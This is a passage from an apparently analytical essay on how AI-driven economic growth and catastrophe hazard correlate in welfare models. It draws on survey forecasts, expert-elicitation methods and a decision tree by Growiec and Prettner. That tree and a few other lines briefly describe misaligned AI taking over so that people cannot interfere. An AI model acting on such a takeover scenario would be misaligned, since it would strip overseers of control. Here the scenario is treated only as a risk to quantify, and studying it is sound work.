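Faster progress can also reduce risk over the long run, by shortening the time spent at dangerous stages and by making societies rich enough to spend more on safety. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) combines both effects in a model of existential risk from all human technology, including the risks from AI, nuclear war, and engineered pathogens.

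They begin with *state risk*, which accrues with time. As long as nuclear arsenals exist, each year brings some chance of nuclear war, even if nobody invents anything that year. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the annual hazard at that level. The cumulative risk X is the sum of the hazard over all future years, and humanity avoids catastrophe forever with probability e^(−X).

The effect of speed is easier to see if the sum runs over levels of technology instead of years. When technology advances by s units a year, society spends 1/s years on each unit, so

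X = ∫ δ(A) × (1/s) dA.

Doubling the speed of progress through a range of technology levels halves the risk from that range, even where the hazard is rising. Society will reach the dangerous levels as long as technology keeps advancing, and speed only determines how long it stays at each one.

For this to improve the chance of survival, the hazard must eventually fall towards zero, and quickly enough for X to be finite. Otherwise a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of growth can't prevent it. Freezing technology can't prevent it either, because society would then face the same positive hazard every year forever.

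To explain why the hazard might fall, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner who can give up consumption for safety. The planner lets people consume a share x of what technology allows, and the annual hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ sets the overall scale. More advanced technology is more dangerous (α is positive), and a smaller x makes it safer. They assume that β is larger than α, which means that a society could hold its consumption constant, put all the gains from new technology into safety, and see the hazard fall.

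At first, people are poor enough to value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up nothing, keeping x at 1, and the hazard rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future becomes more valuable. Eventually the planner starts to cut x, and the hazard starts to fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the Kuznets curve in economics, where something gets worse and then better as a society grows richer.

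In their main simulation, γ is 1.5 and technology grows at 2% a year. The annual hazard is about 0.1% today and peaks in about 25 years, and humanity has about a 65% chance of surviving indefinitely. If technology jumped ahead today by ten years' worth of progress, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points, but the annual hazard would immediately rise from 0.1% to about 0.12% by their formula. An analyst would therefore find a positive dependence between growth and hazard if δ is the hazard over the coming year, and a negative one if δ is the cumulative hazard.

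Wealth increases safety fast enough to make long-run survival possible only if γ is above 1. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), extra consumption stays valuable enough that the planner keeps taking risks, and a catastrophe eventually happens with certainty. This makes the mechanism awkward to use in a Monte Carlo analysis, because it is weakest near γ = 1, where a link between growth and hazard can change expected welfare a lot, and works best at higher values of γ, where consumption growth adds little to survival welfare.

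### When the speed itself is dangerous

Other risks come with progress instead of time. Developing a new technology may be dangerous once, after which the danger is over. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this *transition risk*, and they include it by making the annual hazard depend on speed:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × s^ζ × x^β.

The exponent ζ (zeta) determines how strongly the annual hazard responds to speed. Society spends 1/s years on each unit of technology, so the risk per unit is proportional to s^(ζ−1) if policy x doesn't change. Going faster lowers cumulative risk when ζ is below 1 and has no effect on it when ζ is 1. When ζ is above 1, the hazard is convex in speed, meaning that it rises more than proportionally, so going faster raises cumulative risk.

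Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that Jones's models implicitly have ζ = 1, which is why total risk stayed the same in the earlier example where growth and annual hazard doubled together.

A planner who responds to the extra danger by cutting x can change the result. Once the planner starts giving up consumption for safety, a brief acceleration lowers cumulative risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1). The next table gives illustrative values calculated from the paper's formulas with β = 2. It leaves out any effect of faster growth on how much the planner values the future.

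| ζ | Doubling speed, policy fixed | Doubling speed, optimal policy, γ = 1.5 | Doubling speed, optimal policy, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk only) | −50% | −50% | −50% |
| 1 | no change | −43% | −29% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −38% | −16% |
| 2 | +100% | −34% | no change |

The columns with optimal policy are probably too favourable to speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula assumes one safety effort can cover many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the risk from every biological experiment under way, whereas each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Testing AI models for misalignment looks more like the equipment, because each new model needs its own tests. Developing twice as many models a year would then barely reduce the safety effort needed per model.

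State risk and convex transition risk can both be present, which makes the relation between growth and cumulative risk U-shaped. In a made-up example with policy fixed, state risk is 0.1% a year at any growth rate. Transition risk is 0.01% a year at 2% growth and rises with the square of the growth rate. Society has to cross a range of technology that would take 50 years at 2% growth.

| Growth rate | Years needed | Cumulative risk |
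|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | 5.5% |
| 6% | 17 | 3.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 5.5% |
| 30% | 3.3 | 7.8% |

An analyst should pair high growth with low hazard if the growth rates run from 2% to 6%, and with high hazard if they run from 6% to 30%. No single correlation describes the relation well over the whole range.

In the later version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". *Strategy* (2026), a commentary in the business newsletter 2PM, goes much further, claiming that slower progress becomes safer only "under extremely narrow conditions". In the example above, slowing down is safer whenever growth exceeds about 6%, a rate that both Jones's 10% and Growiec and Prettner's 20–30% exceed. The example's numbers are invented, but nobody has measured ζ for AI, so a low threshold is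 as hard to rule out as a high one.

### Objections to the model

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's results for state risk depend on all technology speeding up, including safety technology. In their own counterexample, safety measures improve on a fixed timetable regardless of other technology. Accelerating everything else can then raise cumulative risk from a finite amount to infinity, so a civilisation that had a chance of surviving no longer has one. This seems the most serious problem for applying the model to AI. If AI capabilities speed up and research on controlling AI doesn't keep pace, faster growth shortens the time available for that research. But AI could instead speed up safety research as much as everything else, in which case the model's result would hold.

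In *Scale and Existential Risk*, Goff raises the related objection that the model treats technology as a single thing and leaves out the possibility of choosing which technologies to develop first. Goff also notes that the work is theoretical, not empirical.

Another objection concerns the planner. In a 2019 forum discussion of an early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter argued that the fear of being conquered can motivate spending on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are." Benton describes a similar pressure among AI companies. If rivalry sets the level of safety, getting richer doesn't increase it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy can weaken or even reverse their result, and they cite work by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that finds the actual response to existential risk far from optimal. They also say their argument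 is not a case against regulating risky technologies, because strict regulation is one of the main ways growth lowers risk in their model.

The philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who believe humanity is passing through a temporary "time of perils" have mostly asserted this without a strong defence. The Kuznets curve is meant as such a defence. Thorstad criticised the version in an earlier draft, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe the current model withstands that criticism. But the model only shows that a time of perils would follow from certain assumptions about policy and preferences, which an analyst could doubt.

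Using the model to pick a correlation also creates an accounting problem, because the model's hazard includes nuclear war and pandemics, whereas δ in Jones's adoption decision is the probability that AI causes the catastrophe. If AI-driven growth gets humanity past the danger of nuclear war sooner, that benefit belongs in survival welfare U. Recording it as a lower δ would understate the danger from AI itself. Only the part of the argument that concerns AI's own risks, such as a shorter period with powerful but poorly controlled systems, is a reason for negative dependence between growth and δ.

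### Positive across all worlds, negative among those with strong AI

Many of these arguments don't conflict, because they rest on different comparisons. Capability may drive both growth and hazard when we compare worlds where AI stays weak with worlds where it becomes strong. Among strong-AI worlds, well-controlled AI may be both safer and more useful. Growiec and Prettner describe scenarios for transformative AI that range from extinction by a misaligned system to unprecedented abundance. Both extremes require strong AI, so capability alone can't explain the difference between them, but how easy AI is to control might.

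The following example uses invented values, with mortality the same in every world.

| World | Probability | Growth if people survive | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI | 50% | 2% | 1% |
| Strong AI, easy to control | 25% | 20% | 5% |
| Strong AI, hard to control | 25% | 10% | 15% |

Across all three worlds the linear correlation between growth and hazard is +0.40. Among the two strong-AI worlds it is −1. A standard identity connects the two levels:

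overall covariance = covariance between the group averages + average covariance within the groups.

Here the groups are weak and strong AI. Strong AI has higher average growth (15% against 2%) and a higher average hazard (10% against 1%), which adds 29.25 squared percentage points to the covariance. Growth and hazard are negatively correlated among strong-AI worlds, which subtracts 12.5. The total is +16.75, so growth and hazard are positively correlated overall.

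The overall correlation is positive partly because the analyst is so unsure whether AI will be strong. As strong AI becomes more likely, differences in capability account for less of the uncertainty and differences in control account for more. If the probability of strong AI rises above 79%, with its two variants still equally likely, the correlation turns negative, and at 90% it is −0.36. Two analysts could agree on every mechanism and every number in the last two columns and still choose opposite signs because one thinks strong AI is nearly certain. An analyst who draws a capability scenario first can keep both links instead of choosing between them.

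These correlations also hold for survival welfare if utility is logarithmic. At γ = 2, the covariance between U and δ stays positive over a wider range, turning negative only when the probability of strong AI exceeds 94%. Both kinds of strong AI bring at least 10% growth, and the safer kind's 20% growth matters much less at this curvature. If only the easily controlled kind also extended lives, the negative link would be far stronger and the sign would change at a much lower probability of strong AI.

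## Estimating the strength of the link from surveys and expert judgment

Measuring the correlation between growth and hazard from data would require a record of many civilisations that had adopted advanced AI, showing how fast the survivors grew and how many died out. No such record exists, so the correlation in a Monte Carlo analysis has to describe somebody's beliefs, specifically how far that person would revise their estimate of the hazard after learning how fast survivors would grow.

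Researchers can measure beliefs about the link between growth and hazard in several ways. They can check whether people who forecast fast growth also give high odds of extinction, which measures how opinions cluster in a population. They can ask each person for forecasts under several capability scenarios, which measures how far that person thinks AI progress moves growth and hazard together. Or they can ask people directly how strong the link is, which covers every mechanism the person has in mind, but few people have practice at estimating correlations.

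### Growth forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, used scenarios to study growth. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) and 401 members of the public. About 3% of the experts they invited completed the survey, which took eight hours on average. Respondents gave probabilities for three levels of AI capability in 2030:

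- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant and can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public gave it 18.1%. These figures may be out of date, because a separate panel in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities, though its economic forecasts hardly differed.

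The next table shows median forecasts of annual growth in US gross domestic product (GDP), first considering all scenarios and then assuming the rapid one.

| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

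Even in the rapid scenario, the median economist sees only a 10% chance of growth above 7% in the late 2040s, whereas Jones assumes 10% growth. Economists mostly attributed their caution to slow adoption, an ageing population and limits on energy and chips. Karger and colleagues add that respondents may have relied too heavily on the historical data in the survey interface.

If AI raises growth only from 2.5% to 3.5%, the correlation between growth and hazard hardly matters, because the extra growth adds little to welfare. By Jones's formula at γ = 1.01, survival welfare rises by 24, from 362 to 386. Raising growth from 2% to 10% would add 189.

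The forecasts may also not be conditional on survival. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the same study, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), reports that some economists cited existential risk, social collapse and war as possible influences on GDP growth. If they lowered their growth forecasts to account for extinction, multiplying by 1 − δ would count it twice.

### Where the uncertainty about growth comes from

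Karger and colleagues also broke down the variance in economists' growth forecasts. They fitted a distribution to each economist's answers, merged the slow and moderate scenarios into one, and pooled the results.

| Source of variance in growth | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between people about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
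| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between people about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Economists disagree about growth mainly because they expect different economic effects from equally capable AI, and very little because they expect AI to progress at different speeds. The economist Tom Cunningham argued instead in 2025 that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics".

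The split may be somewhat less lopsided than this. Two respondents can both imagine "rapid" progress but have different AI capabilities in mind, and the method then records their disagreement about AI as one about economics. Karger and colleagues accept this but think the effect is small, because respondents' written explanations described similar capabilities. They also capped growth at 10% so that outliers would not dominate the variance. The cap is sensible for their purpose, but it removes the explosive growth that matters most to a planner with near-logarithmic utility.

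The same shares can also limit the correlation between growth and hazard. Suppose, as an illustration, that hazard depends on whether progress is rapid but is unrelated to growth within each scenario. The scenarios explain about 5% of the variance in growth, so the correlation can't exceed the square root of 0.051, or about 0.23. A finer scale of capability could explain more of the variance and allow a higher correlation.

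The link can be strong at high growth rates even when the overall correlation is weak. For 2025–29, the standard deviation of growth is 1.98 percentage points in the rapid scenario and 1.36 in the other. If both distributions are normal, with means of 3.4% and 2.4% (the second inferred from the variance shares), learning that growth exceeds 6% raises the probability of the rapid scenario from 14% to about 80%. An analyst who thinks rapid progress is dangerous should then assign a much higher hazard to the draws with the fastest growth than to the rest.

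### No survey here asks for growth and catastrophe together

Karger and colleagues report forecasts of many outcomes under their scenarios, including unemployment, electricity use and life satisfaction, but none of catastrophe.

Other surveys cover catastrophe but not growth. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers for the probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The 1,321 answers had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked AI models the same question and requested a 90% interval around each estimate. These intervals can help an analyst choose a spread for δ, but the question didn't specify a growth rate. A 2023 survey question cited in *An International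 Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) comes closer to linking catastrophe with growth, because it covered extremely bad outcomes if AI can outperform humans at all tasks. However, that condition specifies capability rather than growth, and respondents may have assumed very different growth rates.

No respondents in these surveys were asked to estimate both growth and catastrophe risk under the same scenarios, so the surveys can't be used to measure the correlation.

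Individual statements are easy to misread too. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky as expecting growth to stay at 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. The 5% is growth before the catastrophe, so the quote doesn't show that he pairs a high hazard with a modest growth benefit. He could consistently expect enormous growth in the unlikely event that people survive.

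### Keeping each person's answers together

A dispute over estimates of AI risk suggests how an analyst could use paired answers if someone collected them. In 2022 a health economist divided the path to an AI catastrophe into six steps, such as whether alignment is hard and whether a misaligned AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. Forty-two people from online communities interested in AI risk estimated the probability of each step. A simulation drew one answer per step at random and multiplied the six probabilities, so a single draw could combine one person's view of alignment with another's view of whether humans could contain the AI. About half of the 5,000 draws gave a risk below 3%, and the economist concluded that we probably live in a low-risk world.

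One commenter objected that the method treats each person's answers as unrelated. Suppose one person gives 10% for all six steps and another gives 99% for all six. Their overall estimates are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If the simulation mixes their answers at random, the average is only 2.6%, because most mixtures contain several 10% answers.

Another commenter proposed a simple test: multiply each person's own six answers and compare the results with the mixed ones.

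| | Mean risk | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed between people | 9.6% | 1.6% |
| Each person's answers kept together | 17.3% | 2.3% |

The two rows would have differed slightly even without any correlation, because some people skipped questions. The economist thought the gap was too small to overturn an analysis whose estimates differed by orders of magnitude. That is a fair defence of the claim that low-risk worlds are common, but expected welfare depends on the ordinary mean, which nearly doubled.

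Deciding whether to keep or remove this correlation is harder, because it could reflect either the structure of the world or the temperament of the respondents. If the first advanced AI copied a human brain, for example, that would affect both when it arrived and how easy it was to align, so answers to those two questions should be correlated. But cheerful people may also give low numbers to every question and gloomy people high ones, in which case mixing answers from different respondents would remove a shared error.

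The economist pointed out that most of the correlation involved a single step, the difficulty of alignment, and that merging some steps left the broad pattern intact. This is some evidence against a general mood affecting every answer equally, but a mood could still produce this pattern by affecting the vaguest question most.

The same test would work for growth and hazard. The next example uses four invented respondents and Jones's formula at γ = 1.01.

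| Respondent | Growth if people survive | Hazard | U | (1 − δ)U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3% | 2% | 373.9 | 366.4 |
| B | 5% | 10% | 422.0 | 379.8 |
| C | 10% | 5% | 538.1 | 511.2 |
| D | 20% | 30% | 754.5 | 528.2 |

Expected welfare is 446.4 when each person's answers are kept together and 460.8 when averaged over every possible way of shuffling the hazards between people. The difference of 14.4 is the covariance between δ and U. Both welfare figures are well above the 349.5 that Jones's formula gives without AI.

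Shuffling also tests whether the link could be due to chance. The rank correlation here is 0.8, but 3 of the 24 possible pairings lower expected welfare by at least as much as the real one. Four respondents are too few to establish a link. Even with hundreds, the test couldn't distinguish a real mechanism from a mood that influences both answers. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to ask people whether learning about growth would change their minds about the hazard.

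### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

The correlation between people can even have the opposite sign from the one that each of them believes in. Suppose two people both think weak and strong AI are equally likely, and make these forecasts:

| Person | If AI stays weak | If AI becomes strong |
|---|---|---|
| Optimist | Growth 4%, hazard 0% | Growth 20%, hazard 4% |
| Pessimist | Growth 2%, hazard 10% | Growth 6%, hazard 30% |

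An optimist and a pessimist may both believe that AI's growth benefit and catastrophe hazard have perfect positive dependence. But if a survey recorded only their averages, with 12% growth and a 2% hazard for the optimist and 4% growth and a 20% hazard for the pessimist, the correlation across the two people would be −1.

The right correlation depends on whose uncertainty the draws represent. A planner who shares the optimist's view should use the optimist's positive link. If the planner thinks the two people are equally likely to be right, each of the four cells should get a 25% chance, which produces a correlation of −0.22. With a real survey, the simulation would pick a respondent at random for each draw, then draw growth and hazard together from that respondent's joint distribution.

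Comparing best guesses leaves out most of the uncertainty. Karger and colleagues attribute over 80% of the variance in growth forecasts to economists' own uncertainty and less than 20% to disagreement between them. A survey that collects one growth rate and one hazard from each person can't measure how the two move together within that person's own uncertainty.

### Asking people about the link

The most useful question for expected welfare is probably a conditional one. A researcher could ask, "Suppose you learned that consumption would grow by 10% a year *if AI caused no catastrophe*. What would your probability of a catastrophe be?" and then repeat the question with 3% growth.

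The words in italics are essential. A respondent who hears only "suppose growth is 10%" may confuse outcomes with parameters by picturing a world that has already survived and lowering their hazard estimate for that reason.

If survival welfare depends only on growth, the analyst needs only the average hazard at each growth rate, not a correlation coefficient. Suppose someone thinks 3% and 10% growth are equally likely and gives hazards of 2% and 8%. At γ = 1.01, expected welfare is the average of 0.98 × 373.9 and 0.92 × 538.1, or 430.7. With a hazard of 5% in both cases, it would be 433.2. The analyst can also check the answers for consistency, because this person's estimate of the overall hazard should be 5%.

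Some simulations do need a correlation. *Expert judgement for dependence in probabilistic modelling* (Werner, Bedford and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways to get one from experts. One way is to ask for the chance that the hazard is above its median, given that growth is above its own median. Independence gives 50%, and perfect positive dependence gives 100%.

Suppose the answer is 65%. The chance that both lie above their medians is then half of that, 32.5%, compared with 25% under independence. To get a correlation, the analyst has to assume a form for the dependence. If it has the form found in a bivariate normal distribution, the linear correlation r of that normal distribution is

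r = sin(π × (0.65 − 0.5)) = 0.45,

and the rank correlation is (6/π) × arcsin(r/2) = 0.44.

The assumed form of dependence makes a considerable difference. If growth and hazard instead have perfect positive dependence in 30% of draws and are independent in the rest, an answer of 65% still fits, but the rank correlation is only 0.30. Asking about other thresholds, such as the top tenth of growth rates, would help distinguish the two forms.

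Clemen and Reilly (1999), in *Correlations and Copulas for Decision and Risk Analysis*, describe another method that uses percentiles. In their example, an expert learns that a man's height is at the 70th percentile and estimates that his weight is at the 60th. The implied rank correlation is (0.60 − 0.50)/(0.70 − 0.50) = 0.5. Expecting the hazard to be at its 70th percentile when growth is at its 90th would also imply a correlation of 0.5.

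Clemen and Reilly also discuss asking about pairs of cases, such as the chance that the lighter of two men is also the shorter. They warn that this method suits one-time events, such as the extinction of a species, less well. For AI, respondents would have to imagine two separate versions of humanity, each with its own growth rate and hazard.

### How well people answer such questions

Asking people directly for the correlation works surprisingly well. Clemen, Fischer and Winkler (2000), in *Assessing dependence*, compared six methods in two experiments. Direct estimates were the most accurate and varied least, and participants found them easiest. Unlike some of the other methods, they were not prone to mathematical inconsistencies. According to Werner and colleagues, asking about conditional probability ranked fourth for accuracy. Asking about joint probabilities ranked last, and the answers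 often implied impossible correlations.

Asking for joint probabilities carries a further risk, because people tend to overestimate the chance that two things both happen. A small error can change the implied correlation a lot. If someone believes there is a 30% chance that growth and hazard both exceed their medians but answers 35%, the rank correlation under a normal copula rises from 0.30 to 0.57.

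The ranking of methods may not carry over to AI. The participants in these experiments were business students with some statistical training, who judged pairs such as height and weight or the returns on different shares. They could draw on experience, and the researchers could check their answers against data. Nobody has experience of AI catastrophes, and the hazard is itself a probability, which can't be observed directly. Other researchers have found direct estimates unreliable even from trained statisticians. When Morales Nápoles and colleagues asked 14 experts about air pollution in Alabama, direct estimates did best by one measure and conditional probabilities by another. Werner and colleagues report no firm conclusion from that study.

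It makes sense to use more than one method and more than one expert, since Winkler and Clemen (2004) found that adding either can improve accuracy, with diminishing returns. A researcher could ask each expert to estimate the correlation between growth and hazard directly and to estimate the hazard at two growth rates, and then ask them to explain any conflict between the answers.

People with a good forecasting record may not be good at judging dependence between quantities. Werner and colleagues describe a rainfall study in which the experts who were best at judging single quantities were not the best at judging dependence. Combining the experts' judgments according to their skill at judging dependence outperformed the individual experts. A researcher could test respondents on pairs of economic quantities with a known correlation before asking about AI, but a good score would be weak evidence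 of how well they judge extinction risk.

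## Drawing a capability scenario first, then growth and hazard

An analyst can build dependence into a Monte Carlo analysis without ever choosing a correlation. If the capability of AI is what links growth and hazard, the simulation can draw capability first and let both quantities follow from it:

1. Write down a few capability scenarios that exclude each other and together cover every possibility, and give each one a probability.
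2. For each scenario, choose one distribution for growth if people survive and another for the hazard.
3. Pick a scenario at random, using those probabilities.
4. Draw growth g and hazard δ from that scenario's distributions and calculate (1 − δ)U.
5. Repeat many times and average the results.

Even if step 4 draws growth and hazard independently, they will usually be dependent across the full set of draws. A draw with very fast growth probably came from a scenario with powerful AI, where the hazard is also high.

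### An example with three scenarios

The next table uses the probabilities that economists gave Karger and colleagues for slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and their median growth forecasts for 2045–49. The hazards are invented.

| Scenario | Probability | Growth | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 39% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 47% | 2.8% | 1% |
| Rapid | 14% | 3.5% | 10% |

If every draw uses these values, the linear correlation between growth and hazard is 0.79. The two always rise together, but the correlation is below 1 because growth rises in fairly even steps while the hazard rises tenfold at each step. An analyst who mistakenly used the economists' overall forecast across all scenarios, 2.5%, in the middle row instead of their moderate-scenario forecast would get a correlation of 0.93.

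The dependence between growth and hazard lowers expected welfare only slightly. By Jones's formula at γ = 1.01, expected welfare is 356.5, compared with 356.8 if the simulation drew the same growth rates and hazards independently. Faster growth makes the gap larger. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model an "extreme" scenario in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and GDP growth reaches 15% a year. If rapid progress meant 15% growth forever, which is a much stronger assumption than theirs, the dependence would lower expected welfare by 3.3 instead of 0.3.

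Scenarios can also link hazard to longer lives, which matter more than growth at higher γ. At γ = 2, the covariance between U and δ in the table is only 0.06, but it rises to 1.4 if rapid progress also halves mortality. An analyst who varies growth across scenarios but not mortality will miss most of the dependence that affects the decision.

### How much correlation scenarios can produce

Real draws vary within each scenario, and this weakens the correlation. The law of total covariance, already used above for weak and strong AI, shows by how much. If S is the scenario, and E[g|S] and E[δ|S] are the average growth and hazard within it, then

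Cov(g, δ) = Cov(E[g|S], E[δ|S]) + E[Cov(g, δ|S)].

The second term is zero if step 4 draws growth and hazard independently.

The same split works for the variance of each quantity. Let R_g be the share of the variance in growth that comes from differences between scenario averages, and R_δ the same share for the hazard. The standard deviation of the scenario averages is then √R_g times the total standard deviation for growth, and √R_δ times the total for the hazard. Dividing the covariance by the total standard deviations gives

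correlation = r_S × √(R_g × R_δ),

where r_S is the correlation between the scenario averages, 0.79 in the example. Since r_S can't exceed 1, the overall correlation can't exceed √(R_g × R_δ). The limit of 0.23 in the previous section is the special case in which the scenario fixes the hazard completely.

If scenarios explain 30% of the variance in growth and 50% of the variance in the hazard, the correlation can be at most 0.39, and it comes out at 0.31. But 30% is high. Karger and colleagues found that economists' growth forecasts for 2045–49 had a total standard deviation of 2.17 percentage points, and the three growth rates in the table account for only about 6% of that variance. Replacing 30% with this figure lowers the correlation to 0.13.

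Now suppose that differences in how easy AI is to control give growth and hazard a correlation of −0.5 within the rapid scenario. How much this matters depends on how widely growth and hazard vary in that scenario. In the next table, almost all the within-scenario spread in hazard comes from the rapid scenario, where the hazard has a standard deviation of 8.8 percentage points.

| Variance that scenarios explain | Correlation if independent within scenarios | Correlation with a negative link in the rapid scenario |
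|---|---|---|
| 30% of growth, 50% of hazard | 0.31 | 0.20 |
| 6% of growth, 50% of hazard | 0.13 | −0.01 |

In the first row, the standard deviation of growth is 0.8 percentage points in every scenario. In the second, it is 2.3 points in the rapid scenario, which roughly matches the median economist's 80% range of 1.0% to 7.0%. With this wider spread, a moderate negative correlation between growth and hazard within a scenario with only a 14% probability cancels the entire positive correlation created by differences between scenarios. An analyst therefore shouldn't assume that growth and hazard are independent within scenarios just because the scenarios already produce some dependence, especially in the highest-stakes scenario.

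### Growiec and Prettner's decision tree

Growiec and Prettner sort the possible futures with four questions:

- Does *transformative AI* arrive, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people? (Probability p₁.)
- Does it take over, so that it makes the most important decisions and people can't interfere? (p₂)
- Are its goals misaligned with human flourishing from the start? (p₃)
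- If its goals start out well aligned, will it fail to correct them when circumstances change? (p₄)

Catastrophe follows from misaligned goals, or from goals that start well and go wrong later, so

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

In the tree, if AI never takes over, it poses no existential risk, and slow human decisions prevent a growth explosion. Explosive growth and extinction both require a takeover, so the tree's structure creates strong positive dependence between them before anyone assigns probabilities. This dependence is partly an artefact of what the tree leaves out. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that they ignore accidents and deliberate misuse, either of which could kill people without a takeover or an economic boom.

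To use the tree in a Monte Carlo analysis, the analyst should make scenarios only from the first two questions. The last two determine whether people survive a takeover, so they belong in that scenario's hazard. If we treat a delayed catastrophe as immediate, this hazard is p₃ + (1 − p₃)p₄. With all four probabilities at 50%, the takeover scenario has a 25% probability and a 75% hazard. Suppose growth is 1.75% without transformative AI, 5% with it but without a takeover (an invented figure), and 30% after a takeover. The correlation between growth and hazard is then 0.99. Making "doom" and "abundance" separate scenarios, with zero growth in the first, would repeat the mistake of confusing outcomes with parameters.

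The tree also shows that a single p(doom) reveals little about growth. Growiec and Prettner list several made-up sets of probabilities that roughly reproduce well-known estimates, and three of these sets give a p(doom) between 15% and 20%. By the same arithmetic, the probability that AI takes over and stays well aligned, which leads to explosive growth that people live to enjoy, is 6%, 11% and 65% in those three sets.

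### Their welfare results

Growiec and Prettner then calculate how much risk a planner should accept. In their main case, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner should develop transformative AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If extinction is certain eventually, the planner should develop the AI only if extinction is at least 196 years away. With logarithmic utility, the cutoff for immediate extinction rises to 45%, and at γ = 2 it drops to about 0.001%.

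The cutoffs for γ above 1 are far lower than Jones's, and most of the difference seems to come from the scale of the utility function. Growiec and Prettner set utility to zero at a minimum level of consumption, and their published cutoffs imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times that minimum. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption at γ = 1.5 and about 47,000 at γ = 2, whereas Jones uses 6. In an illustrative recalculation that is not in their paper, setting this value to 6 and leaving the rest of their main case unchanged raises the cutoff from 0.28% to about 16%. Their conclusion that a planner with realistic risk aversion would reject almost any risky AI therefore depends heavily on the choice of scale.

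Their case for spending more on safety is less affected by this problem because they calculate it with logarithmic utility, where a year of life is worth about 11 years of consumption. A planner with this utility would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction.

Growiec and Prettner do not assign joint probabilities to growth and risk. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had asked experts for the four probabilities. They vary the growth rate from 5% to 40% and report the highest acceptable risk at each rate, which lets readers apply their own beliefs. But someone who is unsure about both growth and risk can't tell from these cutoffs how often the risk would be acceptable.

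For example, with logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, the cutoff for acceptable risk is 8.7% at 5% growth and 45% at 30% growth. Suppose the two growth rates are equally likely, as are hazards of 5% and 40%. If high growth goes with high hazard, the risk is acceptable in every draw, and expected welfare is 404, compared with 378 without the AI. If high growth goes with low hazard, the risk is acceptable in only half the draws, but expected welfare rises to 453. Calculating either the share of acceptable draws or expected welfare requires a joint distribution of growth and hazard.

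### Making hazard a function of growth or capability

An analyst can also skip scenarios and make the hazard depend directly on growth. In one of their models, Growiec and Prettner let the annual hazard rise with consumption C, measured relative to the minimum:

annual hazard = ε × log C.

If consumption grows at a constant rate g, the hazard rises linearly, and faster when g is higher. For a society that starts at the minimum, the expected time until extinction is √(π / (2εg)). With an illustrative ε of 0.001, that is 177 years at 5% growth and 72 years at 30%.

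Faster growth can still make the AI more attractive. With nearly logarithmic utility and a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts an ε of up to 0.0004 at 10% growth and up to 0.0009 at 30%. At γ = 1.5, the planner accepts only an ε of essentially zero at every growth rate tested.

Growiec and Prettner also try a version in which the hazard levels off at a maximum. But if today's consumption is 47,000 times the minimum, the hazard under their parameters starts at about 90% of that maximum. Growth then has very little effect on it, so the hazard is nearly constant and this version hardly tests the link between growth and hazard.

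A direct function has no artificial steps between scenarios and requires the analyst to state a mechanism, but it treats the link between growth and hazard as certain. If g is uncertain and ε is fixed, each growth rate determines the whole path of the hazard, which is perfect positive dependence. Drawing ε at random as well weakens the dependence, but for any given ε, faster growth still always means more danger. That would be wrong if growth were faster because businesses adopted the same AI more quickly, or because the AI was easier to control.

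An analyst can avoid that problem by making growth and hazard both depend on a continuous measure of capability, each with its own random variation. The law of total covariance still applies, with capability in place of the scenario. This model is probably better if the analyst can specify how growth and hazard change with capability. Few people can, and it is easier to ask an expert about three described worlds than about a curve.

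### Too few scenarios

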